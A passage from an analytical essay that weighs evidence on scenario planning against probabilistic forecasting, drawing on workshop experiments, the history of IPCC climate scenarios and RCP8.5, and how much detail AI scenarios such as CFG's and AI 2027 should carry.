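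Evidence from company results is weaker still. A field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but successful firms may simply have more time and money for it. In 2004 Schoemaker, whose articles are among the field's most cited, called the evidence that scenario planning is useful "anecdotal". *Scenario thinking*, a history of the method, challenges the argument that it overcomes cognitive biases and leads to better strategic decisions.

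### Experts who read one scenario

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* includes an anecdote about the delivery company UPS. One of the company's scenarios, "Brave New World", described a deregulated global market very different from the one UPS worked in at the time, and it convinced managers to invest in retail locations. The anecdote shows that a scenario can change a decision, but not whether the managers were right to find this one more persuasive than the others.

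Phadnis and colleagues studied this kind of persuasion in three day-long workshops about real investments in American transport, such as roads, railways and ports. The organisers chose the participants for their knowledge of the region. They included chief executives, transport managers and government planners. The experiment went like this:

1. Before seeing any scenario, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident he or she was.
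2. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer.
3. Experts with the same scenario met, watched a video about it and discussed it. Each then divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that future, vetoed between one and three as wasteful, and answered the original questions again.
4. In the afternoon everyone saw all the scenarios, compared the results and answered a third time.

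In the first two workshops, experts changed more than half of their judgements between the first questionnaire and the last. At the second, held at an ocean port, they changed about 70 per cent. But average confidence there only moved from 81.1 per cent to 81.4, because the increases and decreases cancelled out. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have concluded that the scenarios had no effect.

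The direction of the changes depended on which scenario an expert had read. After one scenario at the port, 47 per cent of all changed judgements had become more favourable to an investment. The figure was 63 per cent for investments that the group had found useful in its scenario and 31 per cent for those it had found wasteful. Experts who had started out certain changed about 37 per cent of their judgements, while in the first workshop everyone else changed about 70 per cent.

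Phadnis and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that scenarios can influence experienced people. But the experts were supposed to be advising the agency about the next thirty years, and chance decided which scenario each of them read. An expert assigned a different scenario would probably have favoured different investments, despite knowing no more about which future was coming. This is a reason to worry about planners who read only one persuasive scenario. The effect may be partly circular, however, because the experts' own votes helped decide which investments counted as useful. Someone who came to favour a railway during the discussion would have voted for it and then recommended it.

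The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether experts came to prefer flexible plans after seeing several scenarios. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose between four strategies, from funding specific projects now (the least flexible) to setting money aside for that type of infrastructure (the most flexible):

| Strategy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible | 65% | 50% |
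| Third of the four | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible | 7% | 11% |

If scenario planning is supposed to make people keep their options open, this is the most encouraging result in the three studies, but the reported significance levels make it look more secure than it is. The 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, each of whom answered 13 times, yet the statistical test treated the answers as independent. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible strategies, so participants who had spent the day discussing uncertainty could guess which answer the exercise favoured. Without a control group, we don't know how many would have changed their minds after a day of ordinary discussion. Flexibility also has drawbacks, which may outweigh its benefits for a bridge that needs repair in every scenario.

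### Scenario training against probability training

The Good Judgment Project could check answers that Phadnis and colleagues could not, because its questions closed within months. As part of its tournaments it trained some volunteers in scenarios and others in probability, and compared both with volunteers who had no training. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the two courses:

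- **Scenario training** taught people to think of more possible futures, set them out as decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. It also warned them against giving probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent.
- **Probability training** taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for biases such as overconfidence.

Both kinds of training improved Brier scores, by around 10 per cent each according to Collins in *Better forecasting*. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that less than an hour of training improved scores by between 6 and 11 per cent over four years of tournaments. The gain on any one question is small. A forecaster who gives 70 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.09. A 10 per cent improvement lowers that to 0.081, the score for a forecast of about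 71.5 per cent. But the training is short, and few attempts to train people out of their biases have worked at all.

This is the best evidence that thinking in scenarios can improve judgement, since the project had a comparison group, large numbers of volunteers and known answers to check forecasts against. It may also show how to avoid the problem in Tetlock's earlier exercises, where experts who imagined many futures gave them probabilities that totalled more than 100 per cent. The course taught people to imagine many futures and then make the probabilities add up to 100 per cent, and their forecasts improved. But the project did not test the warning about totals separately, so the improvement may have come from something else in the course.

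The result doesn't support loose scenarios in particular. The volunteers used scenarios privately, as a step towards estimating a probability, and every question had a deadline and a test. A ministry that ended its workshop with four stories and no probabilities would have copied only the first half of the course, without the part that guards against inflated estimates.

### Better writing, more believable futures

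Scenario writers also have reason to care about detail because readers ignore dull stories. Coons (2019), in *Crafting the “Myths of the Future”*, tested the effect of writing quality at the consumer goods company in Colorado where she worked. She ran workshops for a team there, which produced four scenarios. She wrote a good version of the set using a checklist that included conflict, the company's own vocabulary and a consistent tense, and a weak version without the checklist.

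Altogether 165 people read one version or the other and filled in a questionnaire designed for films and video games. It measures "sense of presence", the feeling of being inside what one is watching or reading. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| | Workshop members, good version | Workshop members, weak version | Other readers, good version | Other readers, weak version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
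| Being in the place | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.71 | 1.80 |
| Enjoyment and involvement | 3.76 | 3.54 | 3.40 | 2.93 |
| Realism | 3.85 | 3.86 | 3.67 | 2.97 |
| Discomfort, such as tiredness or a headache | 2.05 | 2.04 | 2.38 | 1.27 |

Writing quality made a large difference to people who had not been in a workshop, but very little to those who had, except in how much they enjoyed the reading. Coons suggests that taking part makes up for poor writing. A simpler explanation is that workshop members had already read and worked with the good version before the rating, so those given the weak version could use their memory of it to fill the gaps.

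The comparison among the other readers also has problems. They were volunteers, and Coons could not assign them to groups at random. Eleven of the 41 who read the good version worked for the company, but none of those who read the weak version did. A story about a company's marketing team probably seems more real to people who work there.

The row for realism comes closest to measuring likelihood, because one of its items is whether the scenes "could really occur in the real world". Outsiders and employees together rated the good version 0.7 points more realistic. This may be because better prose makes a future seem more possible, or because readers responded to better reasoning, since the checklist also required the good version to be plausible and free of contradictions.

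Scenario practitioners often welcome this kind of effect. Eidinow and Ramirez, in *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, argue that a story's artistic quality is part of what makes it plausible, and that this helps decision-makers absorb its content. They also describe plausibility as something people build in conversation. One person tells a story, another doubts it, and the first revises it until both accept it. They support this with case studies, including one about an Athenian debate over a Persian invasion, rather than experiments.

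Tversky and Kahneman saw a similar effect as a danger. They noted that a lawyer who guesses at a motive can strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although the guess can only lower the probability that the whole account is true. The two views are compatible. If the minister gives a future a 1 per cent chance when the evidence supports 10, a well-told story may bring her estimate closer to 10. If she already gives it 10, the same story may raise her estimate to 30. An author who declines to estimate the probability can't tell whether the story is making her estimate more accurate or less.

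Leaving gaps in a scenario may not prevent detail from raising readers' estimates of likelihood. Coons describes interviews that Frittaion and colleagues (2010) held with 30 people who had taken part in scenario workshops about Canada's forests. Real place names and the present tense made the stories easier to believe, and some participants also filled gaps with their own details to help them believe what they read. If they supplied a cause, a scenario with gaps could have raised their estimates just as a detailed one would have, but nobody else could have seen that cause and challenged it.

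### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments varied looseness while holding everything else constant, so the dispute between Shell's planners and the forecasters rests mostly on evidence about other things. The Istanbul study came closest to isolating generality, but its longer version also added a cause. Coons changed many features of the writing at once, and Phadnis and colleagues gave every expert a scenario with a detailed narrative and charts. Derbyshire and colleagues compared "plausible" with "probable" only in the instructions for choosing extreme values. Yaniv and Foster varied the width of a range but asked which answer people preferred.

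An experiment that could settle much of it would use one scenario in four versions, all with the same events, the same causes and roughly the same length:

| | No probability | With a probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Vague terms** | "AI does much of the work of AI research" | The same words, with a 20 per cent chance |
| **Exact terms** | "AI does at least half of the work of AI research, measured in hours" | The same words, with a 20 per cent chance |

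The researchers would assign working planners to these versions at random. A fifth group would discuss the subject for just as long without a scenario, to show whether the scenario adds anything to a day of conversation. Everyone would do the same things afterwards:

- Each group would list the dangers it wanted to prepare for, and judges who didn't know which version it had read would count how many were new.
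- Each person would write down privately what the scenario meant, which would show how many members had been talking about different things.
- Each person would divide a budget between several policies, which would show whether groups without a probability prepared for a wider range of futures or followed their favourite story.
- Each person would forecast twenty resolvable questions about the next two years, and the researchers would score the answers.

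If vague terms help people with different concerns to contribute, the groups in the top row should find more new dangers. If vague terms mainly hide disagreement, the private accounts in that row should differ more. If numbers make people stop thinking about unlikely futures, as Jefferson saw at Shell, the groups in the right-hand column should do worse on the first list and perhaps better on the forecasts. Both sides could be right, which would favour using loose scenarios first and exact questions later. A second experiment could vary generality by adding causes to some versions and details that explain nothing, such as names and places, to others.

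The number of participants needed is one likely reason that nobody has done this. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fairly small difference of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would need, by the usual formula, about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175 people on each side of a comparison, or 350 across the four versions. But people in the same workshop influence each other, so twelve members of one group provide less evidence than twelve separate people. If each workshop has twelve members and the correlation between them is 0.1, researchers have to multiply the total by 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. They would then need about 735 planners in about 61 workshops, before counting the fifth group, whereas Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops.

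Researchers could test the effect on judged likelihood much more cheaply by giving the four versions to people who read them alone. This would show whether vague terms or missing probabilities change what readers expect, but not whether looseness helps a trade unionist and an executive talk to each other.

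## What happened when climate scenarios carried no probabilities

For more than 25 years, climate researchers have published loose stories about the future, joined them to precise models and declined to say how likely the stories are. Other people have used the results to estimate damage, plan flood defences and argue about policy. This history shows what users do when scenarios lack probabilities, but it isn't a controlled trial, because nobody issued a matching set with probabilities.

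### From a story to a temperature

Nobody can feed a story into a climate model, which needs figures for emissions of carbon dioxide (CO₂) and other gases. Many large exercises get these figures by a method called story and simulation:

1. A group writes a storyline, much as the ministry's workshop did.
2. Modellers turn its words into inputs, such as population, economic growth and the cost of solar power.
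3. They run a model of the economy and energy system, which calculates emissions from those inputs.
4. The group compares the results with the story and revises one or both. If the story has cheap solar power everywhere but the results show heavy coal use in 2080, something has to change.
5. Climate modellers use the finished emissions figures to calculate warming.

The Stockholm Environment Institute observes that the method seems to suit exercises where the models already exist and the team only has to match the models' assumptions to the story. A concern that has no variable in those models will therefore be left out at the second step, as struggling governments were left out of the ministry's equation.

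The second step also takes a good deal of judgement. Suppose a storyline says that countries turn inward and the world's population "keeps growing slowly". Three modellers might read this in three ways. The growth rates are invented, and start from 8.2 billion people in 2025:

| Reading of "slowly" | People in 2100 | Emissions, if all else is equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 9.5 billion | 100 |
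| 0.4% a year | 11.1 billion | 116 |
| 0.6% a year | 12.8 billion | 135 |

Nothing in the story settles which row is right, and population is only one of the inputs. A very simple model would be

emissions = people × energy use per person × CO₂ per unit of energy

Modellers could differ by a factor of 1.35 on each of the three terms and all fairly claim to have followed the story. If they did, the highest result would be about 2.5 times the lowest (1.35³).

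Ambiguity causes some of the trouble. The IPCC (2007) gives the example of "region", which different readers of a storyline may take to mean a group of countries, a single country or a province. Local researchers who start from the same global story can then end up with stories that don't match.

One remedy is to ask the people who wrote the stories to supply numbers for their words. *European participatory scenario development* describes using fuzzy set theory for this, in which a figure can belong to a category to some degree. Growth of 0.4 per cent a year might count as "slow" to a degree of 0.6. This suits vague words because nobody has to draw a sharp line. The numbers were fully consistent with the words, but they changed strongly from one round to the next. The study concludes that a team needs at least two rounds and preferably three. A team that stops after one will still get emissions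 to several decimal places, but another round could change those figures greatly.

### Four stories and forty scenarios

The IPCC published the best-known scenarios of this kind in 2000. It wrote four storylines about population, the economy, technology and policy in the 21st century, then used six modelling approaches to turn them into 40 scenarios. The modellers used the same figures for world population and economic growth in 26 of these, and interpreted the storylines differently in the other 14. None of the 40 included new policies to limit climate change.

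The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* stated that none of its scenarios was a "best guess", that they had no assigned probabilities, and that their spread did not represent how likely each one was. It recommended using several. But the IPCC also left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios as outliers, which is a judgement about likelihood even without a number. Leaving out both probabilities and surprises was odd, because Shell had given up probabilities partly to make room for surprises.

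The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 to the lack of probabilities. As the IPCC (2007) summarised his view, if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers inevitably will, without the techniques experts use to control bias. He also pointed out that telling a policymaker that a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless without saying how probable that is.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, a co-editor of the IPCC's scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely. They made the familiar argument from ignorance, that experts' probabilities may misrepresent how uncertain the experts are. Lempert and colleagues (2004) accepted that probabilities could help show which uncertainties matter most, but thought planners might be justified in expecting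 this century to differ in important ways from the last.

Schneider's prediction came true within weeks. The IPCC had just projected that the world would warm by between 1.4 and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100, without saying how likely any part of that range was. Wigley and Raper calculated probabilities in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001). The IPCC had given none for its emissions scenarios, so they treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. They combined these with 25 values for how strongly the climate responds to CO₂ and five values for each of three other uncertain quantities, which took 109,375 runs of a simple climate model. They found a 90 per cent chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C, and a 0.6 per cent chance of more than 5.8°C.

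The 0.6 per cent depends partly on how many scenarios the modellers happened to write, not only on the climate. If they had written ten versions of one story and five of another, the first story would have had twice the weight without anyone deciding that it should. Wigley and Raper acknowledged that the assumption of equal likelihood needed more investigation. Both sides could claim the episode as support. Users did supply the missing probabilities themselves, as Schneider had said they would, but the figure they used had little basis, which his opponents feared would be true of probabilities in general.

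### Asking the experts

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) reported in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* that Wigley and Raper's assumption poorly matched what experts believe. They analysed answers from 66 researchers who had built or used a later set of scenarios. They divided possible emissions in 2100 into six ranges, and each expert compared all 15 pairs of ranges, judging which was more likely and by how much. Ho and colleagues then calculated a probability distribution from these comparisons. Because nobody states a probability directly, the method avoids the problem in Tetlock's exercises, where experts' probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent.

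Most of the experts clearly did not consider the ranges equally likely. With little new climate policy, only 5 per cent of them had a median estimate within the range of the highest group of scenarios, between 104 and 115 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year, and none had a median above it. (A median of 60 doesn't mean that an expert ruled out 110.)

However, the experts disagreed widely. Three had medians below zero, meaning that people would remove more CO₂ from the air than they emitted. The typical expert's median was about 58 billion tonnes, while six models that produced probabilities had a typical median of 87 billion. Some people declined to answer because they objected to putting probabilities on scenarios. The IPCC could have published a set of expert probabilities, but it would have had to choose which experts to rely on.

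In *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith had made a different complaint, about the storylines themselves. The more detail a story contains, the more probable it seems to most people, and the harder they find it to imagine other routes to the same outcome. They thought a set of detailed stories would therefore make analysts overconfident and leave them with too narrow a range of futures, the opposite of what scenario writers intend.

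The psychology behind this is sound, since people do break the conjunction rule when an added detail explains the outcome. But Morgan and Keith applied findings from other experiments to climate scenarios and did not test how reading the IPCC's storylines affected people's estimates. The best-known misreading of a climate scenario also had a different cause.

### How a high pathway became "business as usual"

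Before the IPCC's fifth assessment, researchers prepared four new pathways for climate models. The highest, published in 2011, was RCP8.5. The number is the extra energy that human activity would be trapping by 2100, in watts per square metre. The scenario behind it had no climate policy and a very large expansion of coal use.

*The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) reports that a sizeable portion of recent climate impact studies focused on RCP8.5, which was often called "business as usual". That phrase can mean either a world without new climate policies or what will happen if things carry on as they are. RCP8.5 was one possible version of the first, with emissions at the high end, but many readers took it to be the second and so mistook an explorative scenario for a forecast.

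The mistake could be expensive. Suppose a coastal town expects £100 million of damage under the highest of four pathways and £20 million under any of the other three:

- If the town treats the highest pathway as business as usual, it plans for £100 million.
- If it treats all four as equally likely, it expects 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = £40 million.
- If it gives the highest a 5 per cent chance, it expects 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 20 = £24 million.

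The town might still build for the worst case, because flood defences are supposed to withstand rare events. But it would be choosing caution, and could compare the cost with other uses of the money.

In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters published a comment in *Nature* titled *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. They argued that current policies pointed to about 3°C of warming, well below the level under RCP8.5, and that anyone who used RCP8.5 should label it an unlikely worst case.

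The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the label, as the IPCC had already suggested, but did not consider this a very substantive change. He was right that a new label doesn't change the physics, but it does matter to a town deciding how much to spend. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, was more hostile, noting that a newspaper column had already used an earlier article by Hausfather to dismiss the need for rapid cuts in emissions. This is a fair worry about how people use a correction, but it isn't evidence that the correction was wrong.

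*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) offered a stronger defence. It reported that total emissions up to then were within 1 per cent of the pathway, and argued that RCP8.5 was the best match until mid-century. Critics answered that newer scenarios with lower emissions fitted the near term much better.

A scenario's agreement with past total emissions is weak evidence about 2100. If two paths start from the same level and emissions grow by 1 per cent a year on one and 2 per cent on the other, their totals over the first 15 years differ by only about 7 per cent. After 95 years, annual emissions on the second path are about two and a half times those on the first. So even if a defender of RCP8.5 is right about the record so far, and about 2050, that doesn't show that we should expect the emissions it describes for 2100.

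Morgan and Keith's argument probably explains little of this. Many users of RCP8.5 worked with its figures for emissions or warming and did not need to read the story behind them. A familiar phrase attached to a curve with no stated probability seems to have misled them more than vivid detail did.

### Seven new scenarios

In April 2026 the designers of the next set of scenarios dropped emissions as high as those of RCP8.5. The new set is for the seventh round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which climate modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) calls the old top level implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. Morgan's *Uncertainty in Global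 and Regional Emissions from the Energy System* had listed changes in energy technology and its costs among the reasons that emissions become harder to foresee over time. The new warming estimates for 2100 run from around 1.5 to almost 3.5°C, though *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the modellers' consortium IAMC, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C if the climate responds strongly.

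The seven scenarios still have no probabilities. Detlef van Vuuren had helped to run the study of expert opinion, so he knew that experts could supply some. He and his colleagues object that probabilities for emissions depend on subjective choices that many researchers don't share. They say more about likelihood than the IPCC did in 2000, however:

- "Plausible" means that a scenario has a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring".
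- The High scenario should be as high as plausible and the Very Low one as low as plausible, so the designers expect both to be less likely than the scenarios between them.
- High is not "business as usual". It assumes that governments abandon climate policies and that other trends also turn towards fossil fuels.
- Medium continues the policies of 2025, but readers should not take it as the most likely future.

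This is a sensible compromise. The designers can defend the claim that the extremes are less likely than the middle without agreeing on any percentages, and that claim would have been enough to stop Wigley and Raper from giving every scenario the same weight. But a coastal town can't use it to work out whether High has a 15 per cent chance or a 1 per cent chance. The name "Medium" may also mislead readers, who will naturally assume that a scenario with others above and below it is the most likely, regardless of the accompanying article.

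"Non-negligible" has borderline cases too, and critics have already found some. *The apocalypse machine rolls on*, an opinion piece from the American Enterprise Institute, complains that an older scenario similar to High needs nearly 13 billion people and five times as much coal by 2100. It also quotes the climate scientist Jean-François Lamarque, who asked of a draft whether the designers had ignored the criticism of RCP8.5. In the final version, the highest emissions in 2100 are about a third above today's. That would still take much more fossil fuel than companies can now extract profitably, though less than geologists think exists.

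The designers also judged High plausible on the assumption that climate change does no damage to the economy, farming or anything else. They left damage out because other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate it and would otherwise count it twice. But nobody expects the world to warm by more than 3°C without damage. Anyone who wanted to give High a probability would first have to decide whether it applied to the scenario as written or to a world with the same emissions and real damage.

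Withholding probabilities also made it harder to explain what had changed. In May 2026 President Trump posted that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) discuss his post and also warn against the opposite error of crediting climate policy and cheap solar panels with the whole difference between RCP8.5 and the new Medium scenario, which has about 1.7°C less warming in 2100. They measure the improvement from the average scenario without new climate policy, which had about 3.5°C of warming, and put it at around 0.7°C.

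RCP8.5 was a scenario, not a forecast, so it could not be wrong in the way that Trump meant. But its designers had not said in 2011 how likely they thought it was, so they had no published figure to show how far expectations had since moved. A probability might not have prevented the misreading. AI 2027 gave probabilities, and many people still took its title as a prediction.

### What depends on the physics

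Climate researchers could work with loose stories partly because the last step of their method is much firmer than the others. Scientists can test parts of a climate model separately and check the whole against observed conditions. IPCC's *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities* explains that such tests give them varying degrees of confidence in the likelihood of different outcomes. Van Vuuren and colleagues accordingly show a range of warming for each scenario, covering the middle third of the results from a simple climate model. For their Low scenario, they say the chance of staying below 2°C should be more than 66 per cent if emissions follow that path, but they give no probability that emissions will follow it.

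Much of the work done with RCP8.5 is still useful. Its emissions now look implausible, but the models' estimates of what such emissions would do to ice sheets or rainfall are as good as before. Simulating high emissions can also make the climate's response easier to see. Researchers could do this work without knowing how likely the pathway was, but a town deciding what to spend on flood defences needed to know.

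The science ministry has no tested model of this kind. No physical law like the conservation of energy keeps the coefficient in its equation the same when companies reorganise their laboratories. If the ministry abandons a story, it can't assume that the calculations it made for that story are still sound. Translating words into numbers would make its scenarios look like climate scenarios, but they would still lack a tested model.

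Climate researchers could also measure emissions every year. People could therefore dispute RCP8.5 by comparing its emissions with actual ones, but there is no comparable record of how far governments are struggling to keep up. And the climate changes slowly enough for a slow method to be useful. In the previous round, modellers took about five years to get from the first emissions data to the final climate runs, and by then several of the "future" years in the scenarios had already passed. A ministry planning for the early 2030s would lose much of its planning time if it took that long.

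## How much detail scenarios of AI should carry

Writers who predict when AGI will arrive often disagree about what it is. The term can mean AI that does most paid work, AI that matches an educated adult across many mental abilities, or AI that chooses and pursues its own goals. Climate researchers disagreed about how much carbon dioxide people would emit, but they agreed on what they were measuring. AI scenarios also go out of date faster than climate scenarios, and the governments and companies that appear in them may change their plans after reading them.

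### One label, many dates

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will overtake people. It asks about this in two ways. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. "Full automation of labour" comes when people could build machines that do the same for any occupation. The last two rounds gave these years for a 50 per cent chance of each:

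| Survey | Researchers | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 survey. The newer figures, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

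Sarma and colleagues say the date for full automation is later because full automation also requires economic deployment. But the definition covers only what people could build. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, unless a job is more than its tasks, so a consistent forecaster would not put full automation 56 years after such a machine. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and wording contribute.

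A summary such as "researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s" therefore doesn't show how much the answer depends on which question was asked. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and reporting a range, from a 20 per cent chance by 2048 to an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range is imprecise and leaves out 40 per cent of the probability, but it represents the forecasts more fairly than either median.

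Loose wording can also hide what people believe from each other. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people use it widely, and it measurably changes society. Suppose four people give these dates (all invented):

| | Exists | Widely used | Changes the economy | What the person says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | "AGI by 2030" |
| Economist | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | "No major effect before 2045" |
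| Official | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | "AGI in the early 2030s" |
| Adviser | 2033 | 2045 | 2060 | "AGI in the early 2030s" |

The researcher and the economist may argue although they expect the same future, while the official and the adviser will agree at once and then disagree about whether to retrain workers now. A facilitator could uncover either misunderstanding by asking each pair for a date for each stage. But clearer terms won't settle every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

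A written definition may not remove the vagueness either. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. About 22 per cent said AGI already existed, and 24 per cent expected it within two years. The sample is small, but the respondents could all try the systems they were judging, so they probably disagreed about what counts as "a wide range".

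Forecasting platforms avoid ambiguity about "AGI" by writing a test that a judge can apply. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out that a checkable test is usually narrower than what people mean by AGI, and so easier to pass, which probably makes the date too early for anyone using the broader meaning. A scenario author can avoid the ambiguity without a test by leaving out "AGI" and describing what the AI does and who uses it.

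### How long a detail lasts

METR's measurements of software tasks show how quickly a number can become outdated. The longest task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success rose from 1.5 hours to just over three between 20 April and 8 May 2026. In its April survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

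Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which the length of such tasks had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that rate continued, the number of months needed to reach eight hours would be

7 × log₂(8 ÷ current length)

This gives a date of September 2027 from the April figure (17 months) and late February 2027 from the May figure (just under 10 months). One new measurement moved the date more than six months earlier. The trend may not continue, but an author who had built a chapter around the April figure would have had to start it again within three weeks.

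Suppose three authors had written about this in April:

| Sentence | Position after 8 May |
|---|---|
| "At the end of 2026, the best AI can complete software tasks of two hours, but no longer, with 80 per cent success." | Almost certainly wrong |
| "Before 2030, AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success." | Still open, and could fail |
| "AI completes increasingly substantial tasks." | Still true, as it would be in nearly any future |

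The sentence about 2030 lasts longer because it is general, but it still rules something out. The sentence about "substantial" tasks lasts because nobody can tell when it has failed. An author who wants a scenario to last should therefore leave out details but state clearly what the scenario rules out. Lasting is not enough to make a scenario successful, because a claim that rules nothing out can never be proved wrong.

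### When a forecast changes events

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The chip industry came to plan around this rate because companies expected to lose to their rivals if they fell behind it. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as quoted by Sarma and colleagues. The prophecy was useful because it helped firms and governments coordinate their investments.

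A story about an AI race could fulfil itself less happily. Let two governments each decide whether to race or hold back, and give the outcomes these invented values for one of them:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If the government thinks its rival will race with probability p, racing has an expected payoff of 3 − p and holding back has one of 4 − 4p, so racing is better when p is above one third. At 20 per cent the government holds back, but if a vivid scenario raises its estimate to 40 per cent, it races. If the rival has read the same scenario, both race even if neither wanted to, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had held back.

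The same story could also prevent the race. If readers come to believe that a race between the two governments would end in disaster, the 2 in the corner might become −5. Each government would then hold back even if it were certain that the other was racing. A scenario such as AI 2027, which has both a race and a disaster, gives readers reasons both to race and to hold back, and its effect depends on which part they believe. An official who finds the rivalry realistic but the ending absurd will see only a reason to hurry.

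Leaving out the dates or the countries' names would not obviously help, because "governments race to build powerful AI" would also lead readers to expect a race. A set of scenarios that includes a believable agreement between governments might help more. However, a small model can't show how real governments would respond, and Moore's Law concerned companies that already wanted to build faster chips.

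Warnings that work create a problem for anyone who wants to score them. If a ministry reads that its regulator will fail to fill its posts, and so raises salaries, the forecast will look wrong. A forecaster who understands the effect can allow for it. Suppose the chance of failure is 60 per cent if nobody publishes a forecast, and each ten points in a published forecast lead to enough extra spending to cut it by five. A published forecast of q is accurate when

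q = 60 − 0.5q

so the forecaster should publish 40. In practice no one knows the size of the effect so exactly. It is usually easier to make the forecast conditional on salaries staying as they are.

### Five scenarios with ten endings

In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes five scenarios in much more detail than a workshop's four stories, without committing to one future. The scenarios differ in whether progress is gradual or is fast because AI automates AI research, and in whether development is concentrated under one dominant actor or spread among several. They are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

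CFG arrived at the two variables at the end of a longer process. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important and reasonably independent of each other. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, agree to restrict the development of advanced AI. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten groups. It gives four examples of combinations it ruled out. Applied literally as rules, these would still leave 210 of the 512, so most of the selection depended on the team's judgement. Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts. According to CFG, the British government also used this approach for its AI scenarios for 2030.

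One combination that CFG's filter removed was an arms race without automated AI research, on the grounds that AI would probably not become a national security priority without such automation. This excluded the possibility that governments start racing only because they expect the automation, before it arrives.

Sharp thresholds did not prevent every misunderstanding, either. CFG defines a "narrow" American lead over China as less than one year in its list of factors, but as at least one year when explaining why it ruled out a combination. If a careful team can reverse its own definition, a minister's staff can too, so a definition needs to appear next to the scenario that uses it.

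CFG specified many details. Its stories proceed year by year and include figures for the computing power behind the largest models. It deliberately left other details open. The companies are fictional, and in Plateau an unnamed European country "surges ahead". CFG also considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it because it wanted readers to appreciate each future and the decisions that lead to it.

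Parts of the scenario set were out of date before it was published. One of the original 25 factors was the US presidential election of November 2024, but the team was still working in April 2025. In Plateau, progress has levelled off by late 2026 and AI agents lose track of long tasks, whereas METR's estimate of the length of software tasks AI can complete roughly doubled that spring. CFG didn't assign the scenario a probability, and one benchmark doesn't measure everything AI can do, so this doesn't make Plateau a failed forecast. But a planner who wants to test plans against slow AI progress now needs a scenario in which the slowdown starts later.

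### What "automated AI research" means

Most of these accounts depend on how far AI automates AI research, and their authors measure it differently:

| Source | Threshold or measure |
|---|---|
| CFG | AI could make the whole process at least three times as fast, whether or not anyone uses it that way |
| Sarma and colleagues | AI substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research |
| AI 2027 | A factor by which AI speeds up progress, starting at 1.5 in early 2026 |

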